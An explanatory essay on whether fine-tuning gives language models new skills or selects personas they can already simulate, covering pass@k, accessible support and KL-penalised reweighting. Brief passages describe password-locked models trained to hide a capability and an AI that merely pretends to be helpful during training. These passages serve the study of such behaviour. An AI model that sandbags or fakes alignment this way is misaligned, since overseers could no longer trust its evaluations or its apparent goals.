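# Whether fine-tuning gives a language model new capabilities or selects among characters it can already simulate

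## Base models, post-training and the assistant as a character

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network on trillions of words of web pages, books, code and conversation, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and each stage of it is called fine-tuning.

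Researchers disagree about what post-training does. A base model can already continue a text in the manner of a physicist, a teenager or a robot from a novel. Fine-tuning may only select one helpful character from this range and make the model play it consistently, or it may also give the model abilities that no prompt could have drawn out of the base model.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the document and computes a loss of −log₂ P, where P is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. To generate text,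 a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

This procedure rewards a network for learning arithmetic, although it has no explicit arithmetic objective. Suppose a document works out 36 × 47 as 1440 + 252, and the network must predict what follows the final equals sign. A network that can add puts nearly all its probability on 1692 and incurs almost no loss, while one that has learned only that numbers follow equals signs must spread its probability over thousands of candidates. Memorizing answers can't replace calculation, because there are about eight billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, far more than any collection of documents spells out.

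Chess records work similarly. The text is a bare list of moves, and only a few dozen moves are legal in a typical position, so a network that keeps track of the pieces assigns no probability to illegal ones. If the header gives the players' ratings, the network can predict better still by estimating how a player of that strength chooses. For a weak player, the best prediction is often a bad move, because pretraining teaches the network to predict whatever the author wrote, right or wrong.

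### Predicting people

Authors' beliefs and aims shape what they write next. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can therefore predict text better by inferring what sort of person is writing. He gives the example of an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who is not named.

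Suppose the two sets are equally large and share no statements, and an article opens with five statements from set A. A B-type author could not have written it, and an O-type author would open this way one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is A-type, and the next statement has about a 98.5 per cent chance of coming from set A. A predictor that ignored authorship would put that chance at 50 per cent. If the next statement does come from set A, that predictor's loss is one bit, compared with about 0.02 bits for one that infers the author's type.

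Real authors are much harder to infer, but the incentive to infer them is the same. Andreas points out that after a claim that rutabagas are sentient, a plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare. Fiction and dialogue are harder still, because the network has to distinguish several speakers, each with their own knowledge and motives, and often a narrator who knows more than any of them. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of authors' and speakers' beliefs and motives.

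*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) bases a general description of chatbots on this idea. It calls the base model, together with the loop that draws tokens from it, a simulator, a term from a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. It calls the characters the simulator produces simulacra, though they are now more commonly called personas. A persona is a real, fictional or artificial character whose speech and behaviour the model can simulate.

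A simulator keeps many possible characters open, unlike an actor who has studied one part. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot generates each answer to fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the text so far rules out some characters and leaves a probability distribution over the rest. This is also why a long conversation can move a chatbot into a character its designers never intended.

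A character can get something wrong that the network simulating it gets right. Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a short story in which Pat, who has never seen the demonstration before, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model continued the story by having Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that Pat was wrong because both fall at the same rate without air resistance. When the story made Pat a physicist, Pat's prediction was correct. The same weights produced both the mistake and the correction in the first story, so judging the network by Pat's answer there would underrate it.

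Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. They also deny that the simulator has beliefs or goals of its own. Their account covers base models, and they warn that the separation between simulator and character may start to break down under fine-tuning.

### An assistant made by prompting

A base model continues whatever document it is given, so a developer can get a rough assistant out of it without changing its weights. The developer gives it what looks like the transcript of a conversation between a human and a helpful AI, with the user's question as the human's latest line, and the model writes the AI's reply.

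Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic prompted language models with fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two members of the team wrote the conversations ad hoc. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request. Models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour, as one would expect if the conversations identify a type of character and the network fills in the rest from what it has learned about such characters.

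When a network is given a prompt C, it predicts the text X that follows from P(X | C), whereas fine-tuning on C changes P(X) itself, the probabilities the network assigns to text in general. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its prompt gives 64 a probability close to 1 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list isn't especially likely to start with 64, although it will continue the count once someone begins it.

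Fine-tuning can reproduce the effect of a prompt. In what Askell and colleagues call context distillation, the developer fine-tunes a network, without the prompt, to match the predictions that the original network makes with the prompt. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between P(X | C) from the original network and P(X) from the new one. The new network no longer needs the fourteen conversations in the prompt because their effect is now in its weights. In this case, the fine-tuning target comes entirely from the base model and 4,600 words of dialogue.

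Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting could achieve very much. A prompted model might only imitate some blend of what its training text contains, and so never exceed the performance shown there. It could also merely appear honest, for example by implying that it can book a flight because helpful people in transcripts can.

### What each stage of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different documents. The developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and trains the network to reproduce the responses token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect of post-training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive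 order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, gives the name and the dates of both terms in two sentences and stops. The base model could already supply the fact, and post-training added the habit of treating the sentence as a question.

In training on human preferences, people compare two whole responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses as those people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons. Both approaches give the model evidence about what to avoid as well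 as what to produce, while supervised examples show only what to produce. Lambert describes the effect as mostly a change in style, with a smaller gain in capability.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a program. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every prompt has an unambiguous check, nobody has to train a reward model whose errors could outweigh the training signal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

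The source of the training text matters most to whether fine-tuning adds new capabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers written by someone else, which may contain things the base model would never have produced. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are the same and the model has no successful answer to learn from.

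Developers combine the stages in different orders and amounts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts of training data for one reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes with its data. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Preference training used about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts.

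### Two views of what fine-tuning does

The selection view starts from those proportions. A base model has had to imitate mathematicians, programmers and patient teachers to predict its corpus, so whatever it needed for that is already in the weights. But it is unreliable, because a question on a web page may precede an answer, a joke or ten more questions. A modest amount of fine-tuning can settle which of these the model should write. The gains may still be large. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, because the best teams improve a fixed chassis over one season by more than they gain from one year's chassis to the next. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a strong form of the selection view, holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that post-training refines an Assistant character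 roughly within the space of personas the network already has.

According to the creation view, post-training can now give a model new capabilities. A model that learns from its own successes can make a rare step routine and combine it with others, reaching solutions that its base model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts. Supervised examples from a stronger model can teach methods that the base model never had, and a tool-calling format that a company invents after pretraining appears nowhere in the pretraining corpus. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues write that post-training is used to "refine behaviors and unlock new skills", and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports preference data that improve the model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone achieves. Even Lambert, who argued for the selection view under the name "elicitation theory", now expects it to hold only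 for lighter post-training recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which popularised verifiable rewards, took about 5 per cent as much computing time as pretraining its base model, and developers have since greatly increased the computing time they use for reinforcement learning.

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not determine whether training selects existing capabilities or creates new ones. Supervised examples can introduce behaviour from outside the model, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. For any training run, they would ask whether it reweights behaviour the model could already produce or extends what it can produce, and the answer can differ from one skill to another.

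If fine-tuning selects among characters the base model can already simulate, the base model sets the limit on what a deployed assistant can do. The Assistant, the character whose lines the deployed model writes, may perform well below that limit, as Pat did. Tests of the Assistant would then understate the network's abilities, and a better prompt or a little more fine-tuning could bring out abilities that nobody saw before release, including skills that training had only stopped the Assistant from displaying. If fine-tuning creates new capabilities, the limit changes with every large training run. Tests of the base model would then be a poor guide to the finished assistant's abilities, and a developer would have to measure them again after each run.

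## What would count as a new capability

Both views need a way to tell a new capability from an old one that the base model seldom showed. A rise in accuracy can't distinguish the two. If fine-tuning takes a model from 40 to 70 per cent on a set of problems, the model may now solve problems that were beyond it, or it may solve the same problems more consistently. Loss curves have the same weakness, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway et al., 2026) points out, because loss falls with more data whether fine-tuning brings out a latent capability or teaches a missing one. The answer depends on how researchers define what the base model "could already do", and different definitions can give opposite answers for the same training run.

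### Every string has some probability

Taken literally, a model can produce a text if it gives that text a probability above zero. The set of all such texts is the model's strict support, and fine-tuning never adds anything to it. The network's last step assigns each token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

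A language model's softmax exponentiates finite scores, so every token has a positive probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite string has a positive probability too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues add in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see them by sampling.

Under this definition, a model needs very little to count as already having a capability. A generator that draws each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 50-token program once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts on average. Its strict support still contains that program, along with every proof and every poem. Training that turned the generator into a competent programmer would therefore add no new capability.

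Even the literal claim depends on how one samples. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, for example, 95 per cent, and discards the rest. Discarded tokens have zero probability, so changing the sampling setting can change which texts a model can produce, even when its weights stay the same.

### Success within k attempts

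A more useful definition limits the number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,024 |
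|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 programming problems. They drew n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed its tests, and for k up to 100 calculated

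pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of the 200 programs pass, the formula gives 75 per cent for k = 100.

Putting the observed rate of 1 per cent straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 63 per cent instead, but this shortcut is biased downwards. For a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent, Chen and colleagues' formula would average the correct 63 per cent over many repetitions of the experiment, while the shortcut would average about 55.

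Success rates also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had 100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

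*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary of a model's capability by pass@k. A problem lies inside the boundary if any of k samples solves it, with k typically in the hundreds or low thousands. By this measure, training has added a capability if the trained model solves problems at large k that the base model does not.

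*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems for which pass@k stays above zero as k grows without limit. The paper calls a change capability expansion if the trained model's set includes a problem that the base model's doesn't, and efficiency improvement if both models can solve a problem but the trained one succeeds more often on a single attempt.

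With unlimited attempts, however, pass@k is equivalent to strict support. It approaches 1 for any success rate above zero, so with a plain softmax every model's boundary contains every problem. Zhai and colleagues counted a problem as solvable if a model solved it at least once in 64 attempts. A model with a 1 per cent success rate fails 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time, so some problems that look newly solvable may already have been within the base model's range. A run of failures only sets an upper limit on the success rate. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.037 per cent. After 64 failures, the same calculation gives a limit of 4.6 per cent.

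For models that use tools, Zhai and colleagues specify two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help.

### When a large k rewards guessing

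A larger k detects rarer abilities, but it also counts more lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random gets 0.1 per cent of the problems right on a single attempt, about 64 per cent within 1,024 attempts and more than 99.9 per cent within 8,192. Wu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model that solves 31 per cent of the 2024 contest in one attempt, and it solved 93.3 per cent within 8,192. With that many attempts, random guessing gets a higher pass@k score than a model that can do a good part of the mathematics.

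*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, given 8,192 attempts, solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once. The answers took only 30 different values, so repeated guessing could produce that score. The paper instead proposes Cover@τ, the fraction of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time scores 50 per cent on a single attempt, as does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. At τ = 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ score is zero and the second's is 50 per cent.

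Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. As k grows, the weight shifts towards lower values of τ, and at k = 100 about 95 per cent of it falls on values below 3 per cent. But a high threshold can miss useful abilities. A model that finds a valid proof one time in twenty is unreliable, yet anyone with an automatic proof checker can use it, and a threshold of 20 per cent would score that ability as absent.

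Other researchers restrict the test. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options has a 99 per cent chance of producing the right answer within 16 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that larger values measure repeated guessing and make models harder to tell apart.

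To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues included programming problems, where a guess almost never passes every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on the mathematics problems it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. It had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a school-level set and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky answers should be most common on these problems, so the check is a good reason to think that the base model's successes were mostly real. But it covers only about thirty problems and provides little evidence about problem sets with fewer possible answers.

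### Accessible support and four regimes

Li and Liu replace strict support with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can in practice produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes a behaviour already in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it adds a behaviour to the set. They distinguish four regimes by how hard the behaviour is for the base model to reach.

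The easiest case is behaviour that the base model already produces regularly and that the training examples cover well, such as answering in a set format. Fine-tuning only makes this behaviour more consistent, and supervised and reinforcement learning may produce similar results.

Some behaviour is rare but reachable, meaning that it seldom appears in a single attempt but turns up in a large batch. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a batch of 32 attempts contains a success a little over a quarter of the time, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to make the behaviour common. Benchmark scores can then jump even though the base model could already do the task, and Li and Liu think this case is especially easy to mistake for the creation of a new capability. They also warn against comparing reinforcement learning here with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples. A fairer comparison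 would be with supervised fine-tuning on successes selected from the model's own attempts, because both methods would then have the same information.

Other behaviour lies behind barriers, where the model must get through a series of unlikely steps to succeed at all. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and one mistake ruins the result. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million. If a program checks every step and the model can retry the ones it gets wrong, the model finishes after trying about 40 steps on average, counting retries. More sampling hardly helps here, but search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can help enormously. Li and Liu put the strongest cases of reinforcement learning creating capabilities in this category, and they credit the whole system of search, checking and reward.

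Finally, a behaviour may be unsupported, meaning that the base model never produces it, so a reward has nothing to reinforce, and no demonstration contains it. Li and Liu define this regime by a probability of zero. A softmax only approaches zero, so in practice the probability is too small for the behaviour to appear within any practical sampling budget. They add that "unsupported does not mean impossible forever", because new data or a different architecture can supply what is missing.

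Codex is an example of new data adding a capability. Chen and colleagues trained GPT models on 100 billion tokens of public code to make it. Given 100 attempts at each test problem, GPT models with up to a few billion weights solved almost none, while a Codex model with only 85 million weights solved about a fifth. Starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but did not improve the final result over starting from scratch, which suggests that the code supplied most of the skill. Chen and colleagues call this fine-tuning, although few later fine-tuning datasets are nearly as large.

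Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea but don't fix one way to measure it. Wu and colleagues measure it by choosing a threshold ε and counting a problem as accessible when the model's chance of solving it exceeds ε. Training that raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten moves the problem past any reasonable threshold. That training has created a capability in the practical sense, even if it only multiplied a probability that the base model already assigned.

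For this reason, the same result can support both sides. Zhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning expanded what a tool-using model could do on questions that need a chain of searches. They attribute the expansion to a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, and Li and Liu would use the term "elicitation" for reweighting within the accessible set. Unless the two groups first agree on a budget, they can agree on every measurement and still describe the result in opposite terms.

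### Three test cases

The random text generator has every capability under strict support but almost none under accessible support, because no feasible budget of attempts will produce a working page of code. The program that prints random numbers from 0 to 999 will probably print the correct answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 attempts, but it will never print a correct derivation. A claim about capability therefore has to specify the behaviour as well as the budget. Printing the right number is a different behaviour from working it out, and the usual automatic check on a mathematics problem tests only whether the number is right.

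The opposite error can occur when a model can do a task but has learned not to. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the capability without the password. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the group of models trained with a more robust method of hiding the capability.

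If we measured the locked model by pass@k with an ordinary prompt, those programming problems would fall outside its boundary, and the later fine-tuning would count as creating a capability. Yet the weights could already do the task when the prompt included the password. The boundary that pass@k measures therefore depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison with the trained models even, so a base model might do better in their tests with a more helpful prompt.

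Accessible support can include the locked model's hidden skill if its budget allows a little training. But the budget then needs an upper limit, because enough training can teach a model a skill it never had. The obvious choice is to limit how much information the training supplies about the task. A few examples contain too little information to teach programming, so if a model programs fluently after training on them, the training didn't teach it that skill.

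The third case is a format for calling tools that a company invents after pretraining. For example, a model might have to write a search request between special markers, with the fields in a certain order. Anthropic cites its own format as one that no persona from pretraining knows how to use. The format is in the base model's strict support, as every string is. But with an ordinary prompt, the model would almost never produce it, so it counts as new by pass@k. If the prompt included the manual and a few examples, a capable base model would probably follow the format quite well, because pretraining trains it to continue patterns.

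Tool use has two parts that are best described separately, rather than together as a new capability or an old one. Fine-tuning supplies the convention for calling the tool, which would fit on about a page. Knowing when a search would help and what to search for may come almost entirely from pretraining.

### Skill and character are separate questions

People arguing about fine-tuning often confuse the question of whether the network could already perform a skill with the question of whether the character it writes comes from the range it learned in pretraining. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

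Fine-tuning can bring out both a skill and a character that the model learned in pretraining. For example, base models are trained on a great deal of good and bad code. Anthropic notes that they can write good code but often don't, because it isn't always the most likely continuation. Fine-tuning on good code makes the model write as a careful programmer would.

Learning a tool-calling format adds a new skill to a character from pretraining. Anthropic explains this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the format. The Assistant can otherwise remain the same helpful expert, much as a novelist who reads up on surgery can give an existing doctor character new skills.

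A new character can also come with old skills. Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, is partly an attempt to write a kind of character that fiction rarely offers. Anthropic mentions traits such as being at ease with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside many copies of oneself. A model can take on this character and still explain, translate and program as it did before. Whether the character is really new can be disputed, as it can for capabilities, since one could describe it as an unusual mixture of familiar traits.

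The clear examples of a new skill learned without any character from pretraining are game-playing networks, not language models. These networks started from random weights, so they had no characters to draw on. They learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate. Anthropic thinks language models might move in this direction if developers trained them at very large scale on tasks unlike anything people do in text, such as acting on readings from industrial sensors.

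Persona selection is therefore compatible with post-training adding skills, as Anthropic explicitly says. A stronger thesis holds that fine-tuning only changes the network's estimate of who is writing, as new evidence would. If that were true, fine-tuning could not add skills, because the network could compute nothing afterwards that it could not compute before. Anthropic discusses this thesis and judges it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

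The two questions are still related. Anthropic expects the Assistant's character to explain more of a network's behaviour when the network learns less in post-training, because there is less new machinery that could produce behaviour in other ways. It expects this argument to weaken as post-training grows. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Anthropic did not find that persona selection became a worse guide to its models' behaviour that year.

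## Fine-tuning as reweighting of the base model's outputs

The selection view has an exact mathematical form when a developer trains a model to earn reward while staying close to its base model. The best possible result multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that increases with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes well-rewarded answers more common and badly rewarded ones rarer, but it adds no answer that the base model gave a probability of zero.

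### Deriving the reweighted distribution

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. The base model gives the response a probability p0(y|x), and the reward R(x,y) is its score. Training looks for a new distribution q(y|x) that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) R(x,y) − β Σ q(y|x) ln [ q(y|x) / p0(y|x) ]

Both sums run over every possible response. The second is the KL divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

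Li and Liu find the maximum with calculus, but *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a shorter proof that only rearranges the objective. Since R equals β ln exp(R/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y|x) ln [ q(y|x) / ( p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) ) ]

The products p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Call their total Z(x), and divide each product by it to get a proper distribution:

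q*(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting q* into the objective gives

J(q) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when q equals q*.

For any two responses a and b, the formula implies

q*(a|x) / q*(b|x) = [ p0(a|x) / p0(b|x) ] · exp( (R(x,a) − R(x,b)) / β )

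Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. A rare response becomes more likely than a common one only if its extra reward, divided by β, is greater than the logarithm of how many times more probable the common one was in the base model.

Take a mathematics problem that the base model gets right once in 1,000 tries, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 999, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β). A success rate of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a factor of 8,991 and so a β of 1/ln 8,991, or about 0.11. The divergence from the base model is then

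0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

The success rate at the optimum rises steeply as β falls, from 0.7 per cent at β = 0.5 to 13 per cent at 0.2 and 90 per cent at 0.11. This rise can produce the sudden jumps in benchmark scores that Li and Liu warn against misreading.

### Rewards as evidence

Bayes' rule has the same structure. It multiplies a belief's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and q* as the posterior. If no reward is above zero, exp(R) lies between 0 and 1 and can be a probability. In the paper's example, R is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, q* is then exactly the base model's distribution over texts, given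 that the text is inoffensive.

The mathematics problem fits this pattern too. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and −1 and leaves q* unchanged, because Z(x) shrinks by the same factor as the weights. At β = 0.11, a correct answer then has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of about 1/8,991. Sampling from the base model would give the same distribution without any training if we kept every correct answer and, at random, about one in 8,991 wrong answers. As β approaches zero, the fraction of wrong answers kept also approaches zero, and q* becomes the base model's distribution over correct answers.

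Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why developers include a KL penalty. Few people want a model that always writes the same text, but a model that maximises reward alone should do so if one text scores higher than all others. This happens even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

### Evidence about who is writing

In the examples so far, the reward is evidence about answers. According to the stronger thesis from the previous section, training examples are evidence about the author. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, set out the mathematics of prediction on which this claim relies. If k stands for a possible author, or more generally for any process that could be producing the text, the prediction is a weighted average:

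P(next token | text so far) = Σₖ P(k | text so far) · P(next token | k, text so far)

The weights come from Bayes' rule, as they did for the three types of author in Andreas's encyclopedia example. The equation is exact for an idealised model with unlimited data and capacity, trained on sequences that a randomly chosen hidden process generated. For a model trained on web pages, the equation is at best an approximation.

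To see how the two claims differ, suppose a base model simulates careless writers, who are right 10 per cent of the time, in 99 per cent of its worked solutions, and careful writers, who are right 90 per cent of the time, in the other 1 per cent. Its solutions are then correct about 11 per cent of the time. Each correct solution in the training data multiplies the odds of a careful writer by nine, so four of them move the odds from 1 to 99 to about 66 to 1. The model's accuracy on a new problem rises to 89 per cent. More examples cannot raise it above 90 per cent, because none of the writers it simulates is more accurate than that.

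If fine-tuning reweights the base model's answers, a small enough KL penalty coefficient β can bring accuracy on a trained problem as close to 100 per cent as one likes. But the reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict performance on problems outside the training set. If fine-tuning instead changes the model's estimate of who the author is, a few examples can change its behaviour on every prompt, but it can't become more skilled than the best author it can simulate.

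*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a related idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictor conditioned on some fact about the text, rather than, for instance, an agent that pursues reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), distinguishes this hypothesis from the theorem. The theorem establishes that the optimum is a conditioned base model, but whether trained networks work that way is an empirical question.

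According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the hypothesis that fine-tuning reweights the base model's outputs is plausible but uncertain. After fine-tuning, a network no longer has to predict every kind of writer. Training might therefore keep only the planning machinery that the network used to simulate a helpful person, and use it to choose the model's actions directly. Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may not determine which kind of writer the model simulates. A helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful can write text that earns identical rewards in training, but behave differently afterwards.

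*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures something like a model updating its estimate of who is writing over the course of a single text. A model wrote passages in the voices of three characters, and the researchers then measured each token's surprisal (how improbable it was under the same model) with and without the prompt describing the character. Without the prompt, average surprisal was much higher on the opening tokens and fell towards the prompted level over several dozen more. The paper interprets this as the model moving from the Assistant to the character as evidence accumulates. But the curves are running averages, so the effect of high surprisal at the start would fade gradually in any case, and a model that merely picked up the vocabulary and style would show a similar decline. The weights also stayed fixed, so the result doesn't establish that fine-tuning works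 the same way.

### The cost of specifying and the cost of finding

Suppose the base model solves the problem only once in a trillion tries. The formula still gives an optimum with 90 per cent accuracy, and that optimum isn't much further from the base model.

| Base model's success rate | β for 90% accuracy | KL divergence | Average attempts to find one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 | 8.5 bits | 1,000 |
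| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.062 | 17.5 bits | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.034 | 35 bits | 10¹² |

Each tenfold drop in the base model's success rate adds only about 3 bits to the divergence but multiplies the average number of attempts needed for a success by ten. Similarly, someone who knows a lock's twelve-digit combination can write it down in seconds, but a thief guessing at random may need a trillion attempts.

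If a model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts on average, a trillion attempts at 1,000 tokens each would come to 10¹⁵ tokens, nearly 170 times the pretraining data of the Olmo 3 reasoning model. A training run that samples a million answers would have about a one in a million chance of including a correct one, and every reward would be zero until one appeared.

The amount of information needed to specify a behaviour is therefore different from the number of samples needed to find it. KL divergence measures only how far the trained model's distribution is from the base model's, so a small divergence doesn't mean that the developer could have found the behaviour by sampling from the base model. Li and Liu associate updates that stay close to the base model with elicitation. In the trillion-to-one case, however, 35 bits spread over a 1,000-token answer is only 0.035 bits per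 token, although the answer lies far outside the base model's accessible support.

### Missed optima and weak penalties

The formula describes the best distribution in theory, but a real network may be unable to represent it, and a real training run may never reach it. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate choosing the target from approximating it. Developers also have to estimate the divergence penalty from samples, because no program can sum over every possible response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines a method that adds such an estimate to the loss and systematically pushes the weights in the wrong direction. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics problems did worse than versions trained with correct gradients. This kind of error makes the formula a poor guide to the finished model, but it doesn't give the model a new source of correct answers.

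The p0 in the formula is often a model that has already been fine-tuned, rather than the base model. According to Lambert, developers most often measure the penalty from the instruction-tuned model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes a supervised fine-tuned model as the usual reference. In that case, the formula covers only what happens after supervised fine-tuning, and p0 already includes anything the model learned from the demonstrations.

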